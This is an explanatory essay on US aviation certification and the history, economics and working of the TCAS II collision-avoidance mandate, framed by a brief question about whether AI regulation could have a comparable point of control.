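# Aviation rules that fixed aircraft design, and whether AI has a comparable point of control

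## How an airliner gets permission to fly

Aviation safety law determines which aircraft may fly, who may fly them and under what conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. Most of its power comes from certificates. Congress has made certain activities illegal without a certificate, and the FAA decides who gets one.

Two American rules affected aircraft design in an unusual way. After a midair collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required larger airliners to carry a specific collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A 1953 rule kept two-engine airliners within an hour of an airport, which prevented them from crossing oceans until later rules, known as ETOPS, allowed those that qualified to do so. Both cases are relevant to whether any regulator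 could have a comparable point of control over AI developers, and what it could sensibly require of them there. The answer depends partly on what kind of legal rules these were.

### One airliner, four permissions

An American manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner first needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. Under section 44704 of Title 49 of the United States Code, the FAA "shall" issue one when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the FAA's minimum standards. The FAA therefore cannot reject a design that meets these requirements because it would have preferred a different one.

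Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, sets out the detailed procedure. Any interested person may apply for a type certificate. The applicant submits a three-view drawing and preliminary data, and eventually the whole type design, including drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes, along with supporting test reports and calculations. The standards for an airliner come mostly from Part 25, which covers what the FAA calls transport category airplanes. The engines need their own type certificates. The FAA checks that the design meets every applicable requirement, or that other features make up for any shortfall with an equivalent level of safety. As a catch-all, it must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe.

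The applicant does most of the work of proving that an aircraft meets the rules. Its own test pilot flies the aircraft and signs a report before the applicant makes the flight tests that the FAA considers necessary. These include at least 150 hours of operation to show that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable, or 300 hours if the turbine engines are of a type not previously used in a certificated aircraft. An experimental certificate lets prototypes fly in the meantime. The FAA may make any inspection or test it needs, though it delegates much of the checking.

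The applicant must meet the standards in force on the day it applies. An application for an airliner stays valid for five years, and if the project takes longer, the applicant must meet the standards of a later date. Once issued, the type certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or otherwise ends it.

A type certificate covers a design on paper and the test aircraft. To build copies for sale, a manufacturer must hold the type certificate or a licence to use it. It may begin production under the type certificate alone, with the FAA inspecting each aircraft, but it must ordinarily get a production certificate within six months. For that certificate, the FAA examines the factory. The manufacturer must describe in writing a quality system with fifteen elements, including control of design data, control of suppliers and a flight test of each aircraft. It must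 also name one accountable manager with authority over all production. The FAA may also inspect work at suppliers' plants. A manufacturer can sell or license a type certificate to someone else, but it cannot transfer a production certificate, presumably because the FAA approved that particular organization's way of working.

Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate. The registered owner applies for it, and the aircraft must conform to the approved design and be in condition for safe operation. The owner of a new aircraft built under a production certificate gets the airworthiness certificate "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. The FAA is in effect trusting the factory, and Congress has set a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each nonconforming aircraft that a manufacturer knowingly presents. The United States Code's *Prohibitions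 and exemption* bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate in effect. The certificate passes to the next owner with the aircraft, and it stays valid only while the aircraft remains on the American register and the owner keeps up the prescribed maintenance.

The airline needs permission too. Under the United States Code, the FAA must find that an applicant "properly and adequately is equipped and able to operate safely" before issuing an air carrier operating certificate. The certificate lists the places the airline may serve and the airways it may use. The airline also receives operations specifications, a document that sets out what that particular airline may do. Under the eCFR, an air carrier must hold both documents and comply with them to fly legally. Airlines that fly large aircraft operate mainly under Part 121, a set of rules that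 covers crews, maintenance, equipment and routes.

The manufacturer answers to the FAA for the design and the factory, and the airline answers for how it uses the aircraft. Even if an airliner passes every test in Part 25, Part 121 can still prevent an airline from using it on a given route, or at all.

### Designs that the standards did not foresee

Part 25 reflects the aircraft its drafters knew. When a design has a "novel or unusual" feature for which the existing standards are inadequate or inappropriate, the FAA writes special conditions for that product. These are extra safety standards with the force of regulation, and under Part 21 in the eCFR they must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards. The FAA can therefore assess a new feature without first finishing a general rule, rather than ban it or approve it unchecked.

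The weak point is recognizing that a feature is novel, because the applicant understands the design far better than the FAA does. Congress has tried to address this by requiring anyone seeking a type certificate for an airliner to give the FAA details of any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, including how that system can fail. The applicant must also report later changes that would materially alter what it told the FAA. The FAA must set several milestones during certification at which it reassesses whether a changed system has become novel or unusual. An applicant that knowingly withholds the required information can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

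### How a piece of equipment gets approved

Several electronics companies may want to make collision-avoidance units, and airlines will want to put them in dozens of aircraft models, many already in service. Examining a unit from scratch each time would be wasteful, so the FAA approves the unit and its installation separately.

*TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989), a study by Congress's technology advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, describes this process for TCAS II. The Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics (RTCA), a joint government and industry body founded in 1935, wrote "minimum operational performance standards" for the equipment. It first published them in 1983 and revised them repeatedly as simulations and flight trials revealed faults. In October 1988 the FAA adopted them in a technical standard order (TSO), TSO-C119. One revision was not ready in time,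 so the order referred to a report by MITRE, an FAA research contractor, that contained the missing changes. A company whose unit meets the order can apply for a TSO authorization, which approves the unit's design and manufacture.

The unit must also work safely in the particular aircraft it is fitted to. Fitting TCAS alters the approved design, so somebody must obtain a supplemental type certificate, the FAA's approval of a major change to an aircraft that already has a type certificate. According to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), the FAA's final rule making the equipment compulsory, operators then needed a separate certificate for each manufacturer's unit in each aircraft model. An airline could reuse its approval for one Boeing 727-200 on its others only if they were all alike, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that most aircraft in airline fleets differed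 slightly. The manufacturer of a wholly new airliner can include the installation in the original type certificate.

A technical standard order is supposed to be a performance standard, which specifies what a thing must achieve, rather than a design standard, which specifies how to build it. Regulators and manufacturers tend to like performance standards because they leave room for better engineering. The TCAS II order left some room. It required the antenna to measure the direction of other traffic to within 15 degrees, and some manufacturers were offering about 3 degrees. The FAA called size and weight "market place decisions". A manufacturer can also depart from a standard in the order if it shows that other features give equivalent safety.

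But the label fits TCAS II only in part. Two aircraft on a collision course must not both climb, so their units have to coordinate by radio which one climbs and which descends, and that works only if every manufacturer's unit follows the same procedure. The FAA let manufacturers design their units freely except for this coordination logic. It also controlled changes to the collision-avoidance logic more generally. A manufacturer had to apply for approval of a major change, which only one division in Washington could grant. Most of the RTCA document consisted of computer algorithms, so despite its title it was a design standard for that part of the machine.

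Congress has sometimes pushed for less prescriptive rules. The Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013, reprinted in the notes of the United States Code (2019), told the FAA to replace prescriptive requirements for small airplanes with performance-based ones, and to use industry consensus standards to show how particular designs could comply. Congress's stated reasons were that the average small airplane was 40 years old and that regulatory barriers were holding back new designs. These are legislators' findings, not the results of a study, but they show that Congress took seriously the idea that a detailed design code can keep a fleet from modernizing.

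### Three instruments

With this machinery in place, there are three quite different ways to make airliners safer by rule.

A manufacturer must meet the design requirements in Part 25 to get a type certificate. The operating rules contain equipment mandates, which forbid an airline to fly without specified equipment, and operating limits, which restrict where or how it may fly. People often call any of these a "certification" rule. Congress added to the confusion in 1987 when it ordered the FAA to complete "certification" of TCAS II within 18 months. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the FAA certificates people, aircraft and organizations, and can approve an equipment standard without certificating anything, so the order was open to interpretation.

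The TCAS requirement was an equipment mandate. The FAA's 1989 rule amended the general definitions and five sets of operating rules, but left Part 25 unchanged. Under the provision for airlines, "no person may operate" a large airplane with more than 30 passenger seats unless it has an approved TCAS II. One commenter asked the FAA to add TCAS to the airworthiness regulations as well. The FAA declined because the operating rules did not require TCAS II on every Part 25 aircraft. Under the 1989 rule, a 150-seat airliner needed the equipment, but a freighter with the same type certificate and no passenger seats did not.

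Operating rules routinely apply to aircraft already in service, so the mandate covered both the 3,365 airline aircraft the FAA expected to be in service in 1989 and the 3,100 it expected manufacturers to build by 2003. An ordinary Part 25 amendment applies to new applications for design approval, so it would have missed the existing aircraft and any later ones built to an old type certificate. The FAA can require action on approved designs, but only as an exception. It can issue an airworthiness directive to correct an unsafe condition, and in 2001 it ordered the holders of airliner type certificates issued since 1958 to review their fuel tanks for ignition risks.

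The sixty-minute rule was an operating limit. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane limitations* (2011) bars airlines from flying a two-engine airliner on a route with any point more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, at the aircraft's one-engine speed in still air, unless the FAA has approved it. The rule does not specify how to build the aircraft. Even if a two-engine airliner held an unrestricted type certificate, its airline still had to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport without FAA approval. When the FAA (2007) wrote ETOPS into the regulations, it described the earlier arrangement as "a special authorization under an operating rule". That authorization nevertheless required certain design features, such as at least three independent electrical generators, and in 2007 the FAA moved design criteria of this sort into Part 25.

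A blunter rule, just above the sixty-minute rule in Part 121, prohibits airlines from operating single-engine airplanes under that part. Manufacturers may still design and sell single-engine airplanes, and they do, but a manufacturer that wants to sell to these airlines has to build airplanes with at least two engines. The prohibition binds the airlines and affects manufacturers only by limiting whom they can sell to. How far can an operating rule determine what manufacturers build without changing the design code?

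## How one collision-avoidance design was chosen and made compulsory

The FAA's 1989 rule on TCAS II could determine what electronics companies built because the FAA had already chosen a design and spent years developing it. The most important technical decision came in the 1970s, when the agency chose to build on radio equipment that most aircraft already carried. Congress took the key legal step in 1987 by naming the resulting system in a statute.

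### Three rivals and an installed base

On June 30, 1956, a TWA Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-214 and Cessna 172*, an account of two later collisions. In 1955, only two of the 20 centers controlling traffic between airports had radar, and most airline and military flights relied on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

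Airlines wanted a cockpit warning device that would serve as a backup if ground control failed and would work where ground control did not reach, according to *Air Safety*, a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO). The industry had already begun looking for one before the Grand Canyon collision intensified the search.

By the 1970s companies had developed several collision-avoidance devices. After congressional hearings in 1971, the FAA evaluated three of them, finishing in 1975 according to *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* and in 1976 according to GAO. The devices gave good protection in some airspace but had severe limitations in dense traffic. A bigger problem was that each could detect only aircraft carrying the same kind of device, and no aircraft in service carried any of them, so the first airline to buy one would have got no protection. Even if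 one aircraft in ten had carried the same device, only about one random pair of aircraft in a hundred could have warned each other. The FAA concluded that the devices would protect people adequately only if the government required enough aircraft, including private ones, to carry them.

Meanwhile, the FAA was developing its own system, first demonstrated in 1974. It detected transponders, the radios that answer radar interrogations from the ground with an aircraft's identity and, in newer types, its altitude. More than 100,000 aircraft, about 65 percent of the fleet, already had one. An airliner with the new system could therefore detect most other aircraft from the start, even if their owners bought no new equipment. In 1976, with the airlines' support, the FAA chose to develop this system further and dropped the three commercial ones.

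I think this was a good reason to prefer the transponder-based system, but the system had drawbacks. It could not detect aircraft without transponders. It also took much longer to develop than the FAA had expected, and GAO reported that this delay was the main source of the controversy over the 1976 decision. Like its rivals, it had trouble in dense traffic, because many aircraft interrogating each other's transponders created too much radio interference. The first remedy required expensive ground equipment.

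In June 1981 FAA Administrator J. Lynn Helms announced that the agency would concentrate on an improved version that needed no ground equipment, and called it TCAS. "First we're going to crawl with TCAS, then walk, then jog, then run," Helms said. Engineers spent much of the next three years on the interference problem. They designed each unit to limit its own transmissions so that all the units in an area together would cause no more than 2 percent interference. The FAA then had the design tested in a simulation of the traffic expected in 1995, and the interference stayed within the limit.

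### What Cerritos changed

On August 31, 1986, an Aeromexico DC-9 descending toward Los Angeles collided with a single-engine Piper over Cerritos. The sky was clear, with 14 miles of visibility. All 64 people on the DC-9, the three on the Piper and 15 on the ground died. The Piper's pilot had strayed without clearance into the controlled airspace around Los Angeles. The controller's radar display showed at least a triangle marking the Piper, but the controller reported not seeing it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, mainly blamed the air traffic control system for failing to protect the aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cerritos Crash Tied to Traffic Control System*.

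Within weeks, in September, FAA Administrator Donald Engen announced that the agency would require TCAS on large airliners. It had previously left development and purchase to industry. "We're going to force the issue," Engen said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners*. The FAA had by then spent more than $50 million on research and development, but one official, speaking anonymously, complained that private companies had made no progress toward developing and selling a product, which was what mattered.

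In August 1987 the FAA published a proposed rule that would give airlines three years to install TCAS II on their large airplanes. That December, Congress passed Public Law 100-223, which required the FAA to finish developing "the collision avoidance system known as TCAS II", certify it within 18 months and have it installed on every passenger airliner with more than 30 seats within another 30 months. The deadline was therefore December 30, 1991. The FAA issued its final rule in January 1989.

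The design predated the Cerritos accident. The FAA had chosen the transponder-based approach ten years before the crash and TCAS itself five years before, and the first equipment standards for TCAS II were three years old when it happened. Two days after the crash, The Christian Science Monitor's *California airline crash renews concern over safety, congestion* described a "longstanding drive" to develop such equipment.

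The idea of making the system compulsory also predated the Cerritos collision. After Cerritos, the NTSB again recommended that the FAA speed up work on TCAS and require airlines to carry it once it was available. Judging by their numbering, the NTSB had first made both recommendations in 1985. An earlier disaster had added to the pressure in 1978, when a Pacific Southwest Boeing 727 hit a Cessna over San Diego after the airliner's crew lost sight of the smaller plane, and 144 people died.

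The Cerritos collision turned a slow program into an obligation with a deadline, but how much time it saved is less clear. The FAA has since written that the 1987 law brought deployment forward by almost ten years from the 1981 plan. But GAO found that the FAA had originally expected TCAS II to be available nationwide by mid-1985 at the latest. Both could be right, since units could be on sale before every airliner had one. I am still wary of the ten-year figure, because the same FAA account describes the earlier target as "an undefined future date".

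### The other half of the mandate

TCAS II would probably have done less at Cerritos than its history suggests. Its traffic advisories point out nearby aircraft, and its resolution advisories tell the pilot to make or avoid a vertical maneuver. A resolution advisory requires the other aircraft's altitude, which the Piper's basic transponder did not report, according to *Landmark Accidents Collision Over Cerritos* from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

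With TCAS II on board, the DC-9's crew could have seen the Piper's distance and direction on a display and looked for it, but the system could not have issued an instruction to climb or descend. We can only guess whether two pilots preparing to land would have spotted the Piper in time.

In Public Law 100-223, Congress found that TCAS would succeed "only to the degree" that other aircraft used altitude-reporting transponders, and it ordered the FAA to require them in busy airspace. The FAA adopted that rule in June 1988, seven months before the TCAS rule. The transponder rule covered flights in and above the controlled zones around major airports, within 30 miles of the busiest ones, and above 10,000 feet. Because of the 30-mile requirement, a pilot who entered the controlled zone by mistake, in a case like Cerritos, would still have needed an altitude-reporting transponder.

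In 1983, MITRE estimated how much TCAS II and altitude reporting would each reduce the risk of a near midair collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Without TCAS II, it put the risk at one in every 100,000 flight hours. TCAS II alone would cut that to one in 236,000, a reduction of almost 58 percent. If every aircraft without TCAS II also reported its altitude, the risk would fall to one in 1.9 million, a reduction of almost 95 percent. The altitude rule would therefore remove seven-eighths of the risk that remained with TCAS II alone. MITRE worked on the system, and GAO did not validate its projections, but given how TCAS II works, it is hard to dispute that altitude reporting would reduce the risk further.

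The FAA had preferred TCAS partly because it would not require new equipment on private aircraft, but many of them had to add some anyway. Still, the new equipment added to an existing system and also gave ground controllers the altitude of each aircraft. The rival designs would have needed a separate device on every aircraft, useful only for detecting other aircraft that carried one.

### What the trials could show

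The FAA had some flight experience to draw on when it issued the mandate. In the winter of 1981–82, Piedmont Airlines carried early equipment on two Boeing 727s in scheduled service, with the displays hidden from the crew. In a second Piedmont trial, from March 1987 to January 1988, pilots on one 727 could use a prototype in good visibility. They liked that it helped them find other aircraft, but it produced more alerts than expected and could not coordinate maneuvers with another TCAS unit.

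United Airlines then flew pre-production TCAS II units on two aircraft from January to July 1988. In 2,066 flight hours, the units issued 933 traffic advisories, about one every two hours, and 68 resolution advisories (instructions to the pilot), about one every 30 hours. United concluded that TCAS II substantially improved safety, provided that engineers changed the logic to stop disruptive and unnecessary advisories.

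A trial of this size could show whether the equipment worked, whether it bothered crews and how often it raised an alarm, but not whether TCAS II prevented collisions. At MITRE's rate of one near collision in 100,000 hours, the expected number for United's two aircraft over the whole trial was about 0.02. Almost all of the 68 resolution advisories must therefore have concerned aircraft that would have missed by more than MITRE's margins anyway. These advisories were not necessarily all mistakes, because a warning system has to act before the outcome of an encounter is certain. Because collisions were too rare for a direct test, the case that TCAS II would prevent them rested on simulation and on reasoning about the design.

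### How two collisions became a forecast of seven

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost large airlines $563 million from 1989 to 2003, in 1987 dollars, with future costs discounted by 10 percent a year. Equipment, installation and maintenance made up $543 million of this. Most of the rest was for training, including an extra hour and a half in the classroom for captains and first officers.

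The benefits were much harder to estimate. For its 1987 proposal, the FAA had used a "square law model" of how collision risk rises with traffic, based on the fact that doubling the number of aircraft roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide. The FAA's model forecast four collisions involving large airplanes if nothing else changed. The FAA later decided that air traffic control was too complicated for such a model to be reasonably accurate.

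Its replacement began with the record. Large airliners had been in two midair collisions in American airspace in about 15 years. The FAA put that history into a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for the number of rare, independent events in a period when the average is known. If the average is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* events is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-m} m^k}{k!}$$

If the average is two collisions, the chance of none is 13.5 percent and the chance of exactly one is 27.1 percent. That leaves a 59 percent chance of two or more, which matches the 60 percent the FAA reported. The FAA also put the probability of no more than seven at 95 percent, so it settled on a range of two to seven.

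The seven does not follow from the same calculation, because with an average of two, the 95 percent mark falls at about four collisions. The FAA may have doubled the average to four, which would fit its forecast that commercial traffic would more than double. Or it may have allowed for the uncertainty in an average estimated from only two events, since the usual 95 percent confidence interval for that average runs up to about 7.2. The FAA did not show this step in the rule, so I can't tell which it had in mind. Either way, the top of the range is a pessimistic case and less likely than the bottom.

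The rule's benefits covered its costs only near the top of the range. The table combines the FAA's dollar figures with Poisson probabilities for averages of two and four.

| Collisions prevented | Benefit (discounted) | Cost per life saved | Chance of at least this many, average of 2 | Chance of at least this many, average of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $207 million | $3.28 million | 59% | 91% |
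| 3 | $310 million | $2.08 million | 32% | 76% |
| 4 | $414 million | $1.48 million | 14% | 57% |
| 5 | $517 million | $1.12 million | 5% | 37% |
| 6 | $621 million | $0.88 million | 2% | 21% |
| 7 | $724 million | $0.71 million | 0.5% | 11% |

The benefits exceed the $563 million cost only at six or more collisions. The calculation also favors TCAS II by counting benefits that the system shared with the altitude-reporting rule. The FAA said it could not separate the benefits of the two.

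An executive order normally barred the FAA from issuing a rule unless the benefits outweighed the costs, to the extent the law allowed. The FAA answered that Congress had in effect already made that judgment by requiring the rule. The FAA said it was publishing the figures to help people understand the rule's impact, not to justify it. It also argued that each major collision damages public confidence in flying, at a real cost it had not been able to quantify. That seems right to me, and airlines did lose bookings after collisions. But if Congress had left the decision open, the FAA would have struggled to defend the mandate on its published numbers alone.

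### Objections to a settled design

Seventy people and organizations commented on the proposal. Thirty-three supported a TCAS requirement, though many of these wanted more time.

The most common request was for the FAA to wait for the trials to finish. United had completed its flights, but Northwest Airlines was still flying its own trial when the final rule came out. The software was also changing. In the version United had flown, if the other aircraft changed course after a resolution advisory, the unit could invalidate its own advice and leave the crew to avoid the other aircraft on their own. A revision called Change 6 fixed this and became part of the required standard, but no airline had yet flown it. The FAA replied that any fundamental problem would have shown up early in the trials and that none had. It added that the law did not let it consider later dates for TCAS II anyway. Its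 first argument was reasonable for the basic equipment but weaker for the new software, which the trials had not included.

Foreign governments and airlines objected that the United States was acting alone. Standards for such equipment usually came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, and its standard was not due until late 1990. Foreign airlines risked buying units that met the American rule but not the ICAO standard. The FAA pointed out that Congress had not exempted foreign airlines. It was working with experts from other countries on the ICAO standard, and it required foreign airlines' units to be able to coordinate with American ones.

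James Pope, who supported a rival system that did not depend on transponders, attacked the design most directly. According to the FAA's summary, Pope alleged that 770 people had died in preventable collisions while the agency developed TCAS, and wanted it to withdraw the proposal and certify the rival system, which Pope considered ready. The FAA declined to argue the case again and said that GAO had investigated the allegations twice and found them baseless.

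Pope had a point about the delay, since the FAA's system had taken far longer than planned, but the death toll is less persuasive. It is very close to the 777 deaths that GAO counted in all American midair collisions from 1975 through 1986. Of those 329 collisions, 290 involved only general aviation aircraft, which are mostly private planes. If the rival worked like the three systems the FAA had tested, private owners would have had to install it too for it to prevent most of these collisions. TCAS II was not going to prevent most of them either, because the FAA did not plan to require it on private aircraft.

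Other commenters asked who would be responsible if the mandated system went wrong. Some argued that the government would face liability claims because the FAA had designed and developed the equipment it was requiring, and some wanted the FAA to indemnify airlines. Several asked for blanket immunity for pilots who followed, or failed to follow, a resolution advisory. The FAA refused both requests. It treated TCAS like any other required equipment and held that the pilot in command remained responsible for the flight. It also rejected a manufacturer's suggestion that it make pilots' responses to the advisories mandatory, so pilots still had to decide whether to follow them.

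### A later deadline

Before the FAA issued the final rule, a Senate subcommittee doubted that airlines could meet the deadline and asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to study the matter. The resulting report, *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989), judged TCAS II sound enough to require but raised concerns about installing it everywhere before anyone had seen it operate on a large scale. In the worst case, airlines would equip their whole fleets and then discover a fault that required major modifications. The report proposed equipping 15 to 30 percent of the fleet, or about 600 to 1,200 aircraft, during 1990 and studying the results.

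Congress agreed, and in December 1989 it passed Public Law 101-236, which let the FAA extend the deadline by up to two years. The FAA's *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements and TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) set out the new schedule. An airline with more than 30 affected airplanes had to equip at least 20 percent of them by the end of 1990. Airlines then had to reach 50 percent by the end of 1991 and 100 percent by the end of 1993. The extra time let manufacturers supply units with the Change 6 software, and let airlines install them during regular maintenance without taking resources from other safety work.

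The FAA exempted foreign airlines from the intermediate targets. These airlines did not reserve particular airplanes for American routes, so to guarantee that a fifth of its arriving aircraft had TCAS II, an airline would have had to equip every aircraft it might send or set some aside for those routes. Foreign airlines still had to meet the final deadline, and the delay gave ICAO time to finish its standard.

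The 1989 rule had also required a simpler system, TCAS I, on turbine-powered commuter aircraft with 10 to 30 seats. TCAS I gives pilots traffic advisories but no instructions for maneuvering. Nobody had built one when the FAA issued the rule, though GAO had observed that the proposal alone increased manufacturers' interest by identifying their first commercial market. The FAA allowed six years, until February 1995. Its *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS I* (1994) moved the deadline to the end of 1995 because of delays in development and testing.

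### Cargo aircraft and the word "equivalent"

The original mandate was based on the number of passenger seats, so it left out freighters. In the late 1980s there were few freighters, they flew mainly at night, and Congress did not consider them a significant risk to passenger airplanes. They also had some protection without carrying TCAS II themselves, since an airliner equipped with it could detect a freighter's transponder.

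By the end of the 1990s, cargo traffic had grown greatly and freighters were also flying by day. Two near collisions involved cargo airplanes, and the United Parcel Service (UPS) pilots' union petitioned for TCAS. In April 2000, Congress ordered that cargo airplanes weighing more than 15,000 kilograms at takeoff carry collision-avoidance equipment. The FAA's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2003) carried out the order by basing the requirement on weight and engine type instead of seats, and set a deadline of December 31, 2004.

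Congress had required TCAS II by name in 1987, but its 2000 mandate called for equipment that detected conflicts, guided the pilot out of them and provided a margin of safety "of at least the same level" as TCAS II. That wording seemed to leave room for a competitor.

UPS wanted to use ADS-B instead of TCAS II, although its pilots sent 238 comments supporting the FAA's proposal. With ADS-B, each aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position for others to receive. UPS argued that ADS-B could display traffic more than 120 miles away, against about 12 for TCAS, and could identify each aircraft and show its speed and heading. It asked the FAA to accept any system that reduced the risk of collision as much as TCAS II did. The Cargo Airline Association agreed, and noted that Congress had not required a new system to work with TCAS.

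The FAA read the law more narrowly. It took the law to mean that an equivalent system had to protect against the same aircraft as TCAS II and coordinate its maneuvers with the TCAS units already in service. The FAA acknowledged that Congress had not used the word "interoperability", but argued that a system that was not interoperable could not be equivalent.

This made sense for safety, because two aircraft with uncoordinated systems might both climb. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, also pointed out that TCAS II measures the distance to another aircraft independently and ADS-B does not. But the FAA's reading meant that a new system had to be compatible with the design already installed, even if its developer could show that it reduced risk equally by other means.

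The FAA required applicants to prove that an alternative was equivalent to TCAS, and declined to set technical standards for alternatives in advance. The developers of ADS-B had not applied. In 2003 the FAA stated that no equivalent system existed, which left TCAS as the only system cargo airlines could install.

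## How TCAS II works and why it has been hard to replace

In 2003 the FAA ruled that any alternative to TCAS II had to coordinate with the units already in service, which tied future systems to the way those units detect other aircraft and choose a maneuver. A unit repeats this process about once a second. The FAA's booklet on version 7.1, the latest standard, describes the steps.

### From radio signal to instruction

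To detect nearby aircraft, the unit transmits an interrogation on 1030 MHz, and transponders in range reply on 1090 MHz. The delay before a reply arrives gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply contains its altitude if the transponder reports it. Newer transponders, known as Mode S, transmit a unique address once a second, so the unit can interrogate each of them separately. Older ones all reply to the same interrogation, and in busy airspace their replies overlap. The unit therefore starts at low power and raises it in steps, each time silencing most of the transponders that have just replied. Engineers call this "whisper-shout". The unit must be able to track aircraft reliably out to 14 nautical miles.

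Successive replies show how fast the distance is shrinking and whether the other aircraft is climbing or descending. From these the unit estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, known as tau:

$$\tau \text{ (seconds)} = 3600 \times \frac{\text{range in nautical miles}}{\text{closing speed in knots}}$$

A knot is one nautical mile per hour, so the factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The FAA credits the idea to John Morrel, a scientist at the manufacturer Bendix. Morrel published a paper on collision avoidance a month before the 1956 Grand Canyon collision, according to *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* in the aviation magazine AIN.

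Distance alone is a poor guide to collision risk. Two airliners five nautical miles apart will meet in 30 seconds if they are flying toward each other at a combined 600 knots, but in five minutes if one is following the other and flying 60 knots faster.

The unit makes a similar calculation for altitude, dividing the vertical gap by the rate at which it is closing. It normally issues an alert only when both times fall below a threshold that depends on its own aircraft's altitude.

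| Altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds before closest approach) | Resolution advisory (seconds before closest approach) | Vertical separation sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 | None | None |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 600 |
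| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 700 |

Longer time thresholds would give pilots more warning but also more unnecessary alerts, especially near airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together. TCAS also uses fixed distances, because two aircraft on nearly parallel courses can drift together so slowly that tau stays high until they are dangerously close. At 15,000 feet, an aircraft at a similar altitude that comes within 0.8 nautical miles triggers a resolution advisory even if it is barely closing. When both aircraft are flying level, TCAS likewise uses a fixed vertical gap, which is 600 feet at that altitude.

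Once the other aircraft counts as a threat, the unit projects that aircraft's path and compares the results of climbing and descending, assuming that its own pilot will react within five seconds and settle at 1,500 feet per minute. NASA's *Collision Avoidance System* describes simulator experiments in which airline crews met the five-second limit and reacted to a change of instruction within about two seconds. The unit picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get the separation in the table without doing so. It then picks the mildest instruction that will be enough, which may be not to climb.

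If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the first unit to choose a direction sends a message that restricts the second unit to the opposite direction. Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same moment, and the unit on the aircraft with the higher Mode S address then reverses its choice.

Suppose airliner A is flying level at 15,000 feet and airliner B is flying level straight toward it at 15,200 feet, each at 300 knots. They are closing at 600 knots, or one nautical mile every six seconds. When they are 7.5 nautical miles apart, tau is 45 seconds and both crews hear "Traffic, traffic". Fifteen seconds later, at five nautical miles, tau reaches 30 seconds, and the 200-foot gap is well inside the 600-foot limit.

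A's unit now compares its options. If A stays level, the aircraft will pass 200 feet apart, less than the 400-foot target at this altitude. A pilot who waits five seconds and then eases into a 1,500-foot-per-minute climb or descent will move about 590 feet in the 30 seconds available. Descending would therefore put A about 790 feet below B, while climbing would take it through B's altitude to only about 390 feet above. The unit announces "Descend, descend" and sends B's unit a message ruling out a descent, so B's crew hears "Climb, climb". If both pilots comply, the aircraft will be 400 feet apart after about 11 seconds. The units then soften the advice to "Level off, level off", about 19 seconds before the aircraft pass.

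The 1989 rule left manufacturers free to vary their designs outside the coordination logic. Some cockpits show the advisory as red and green bands on a vertical speed dial, and others as a pitch angle to fly. *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* states that there was no reason to expect one manufacturer's components to be compatible with another's in any respect other than coordination.

### How well it works

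Engineers usually measure the benefit of TCAS II as a risk ratio, the risk of a near midair collision with the system divided by the risk without it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) generated 500,000 encounters from a statistical model of American air traffic and simulated them with various combinations of equipment and pilot response. When both aircraft followed their version 7.1 advisories, the risk ratio was 1.59 percent, meaning the system removed more than 98 percent of the risk.

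The FAA gives a more cautious estimate in its summary of its own safety studies, putting near midair collisions with TCAS II at less than 10 percent of the number without it. The total with TCAS II includes some that the system itself would cause, for example because the other aircraft reported the wrong altitude or maneuvered unexpectedly.

Real pilots also comply less often than was assumed in the simulation that produced the 1.59 percent figure, so that figure is clearly a best case. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, the FAA said in 2025 that pilots follow 65 percent of instructions to climb and 70 percent of instructions to descend, and considerably fewer near the ground. If those rates applied independently to the two pilots in the example, both would comply in about 46 percent of encounters and neither would in about 10 percent. Pilots may well comply more often in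 a real emergency, since many of the advisories they ignore probably concern aircraft they can see and judge harmless.

The Air Current, citing a 2024 FAA presentation, reports that midair collision risk had fallen 90 percent since the 1987 law, partly because of TCAS. No American airliner was in a midair collision between the end of 1993, when the mandate took full effect, and January 2025. At the earlier rate of two collisions in 15 years, about four would have been expected in that time even with no growth in traffic. The chance of none would have been less than 2 percent by the Poisson formula, so the improvement was probably not luck. It is harder to say how much TCAS II contributed, because the altitude-reporting rule and better air traffic control arrived in the same period.

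Before airlines widely used TCAS II, analysts had concluded from radar data that 90 percent of resolution advisories would require a vertical movement of less than 300 feet, too little to disturb other traffic. In service, pilots often climbed or descended much further than that, which disrupted air traffic controllers' work. Version 7.0, approved in 1997, aimed to reduce the number of advisories and the size of the maneuvers. Congress had slowed the original installation schedule so that such problems would appear early, and the delay seems to have been worthwhile here.

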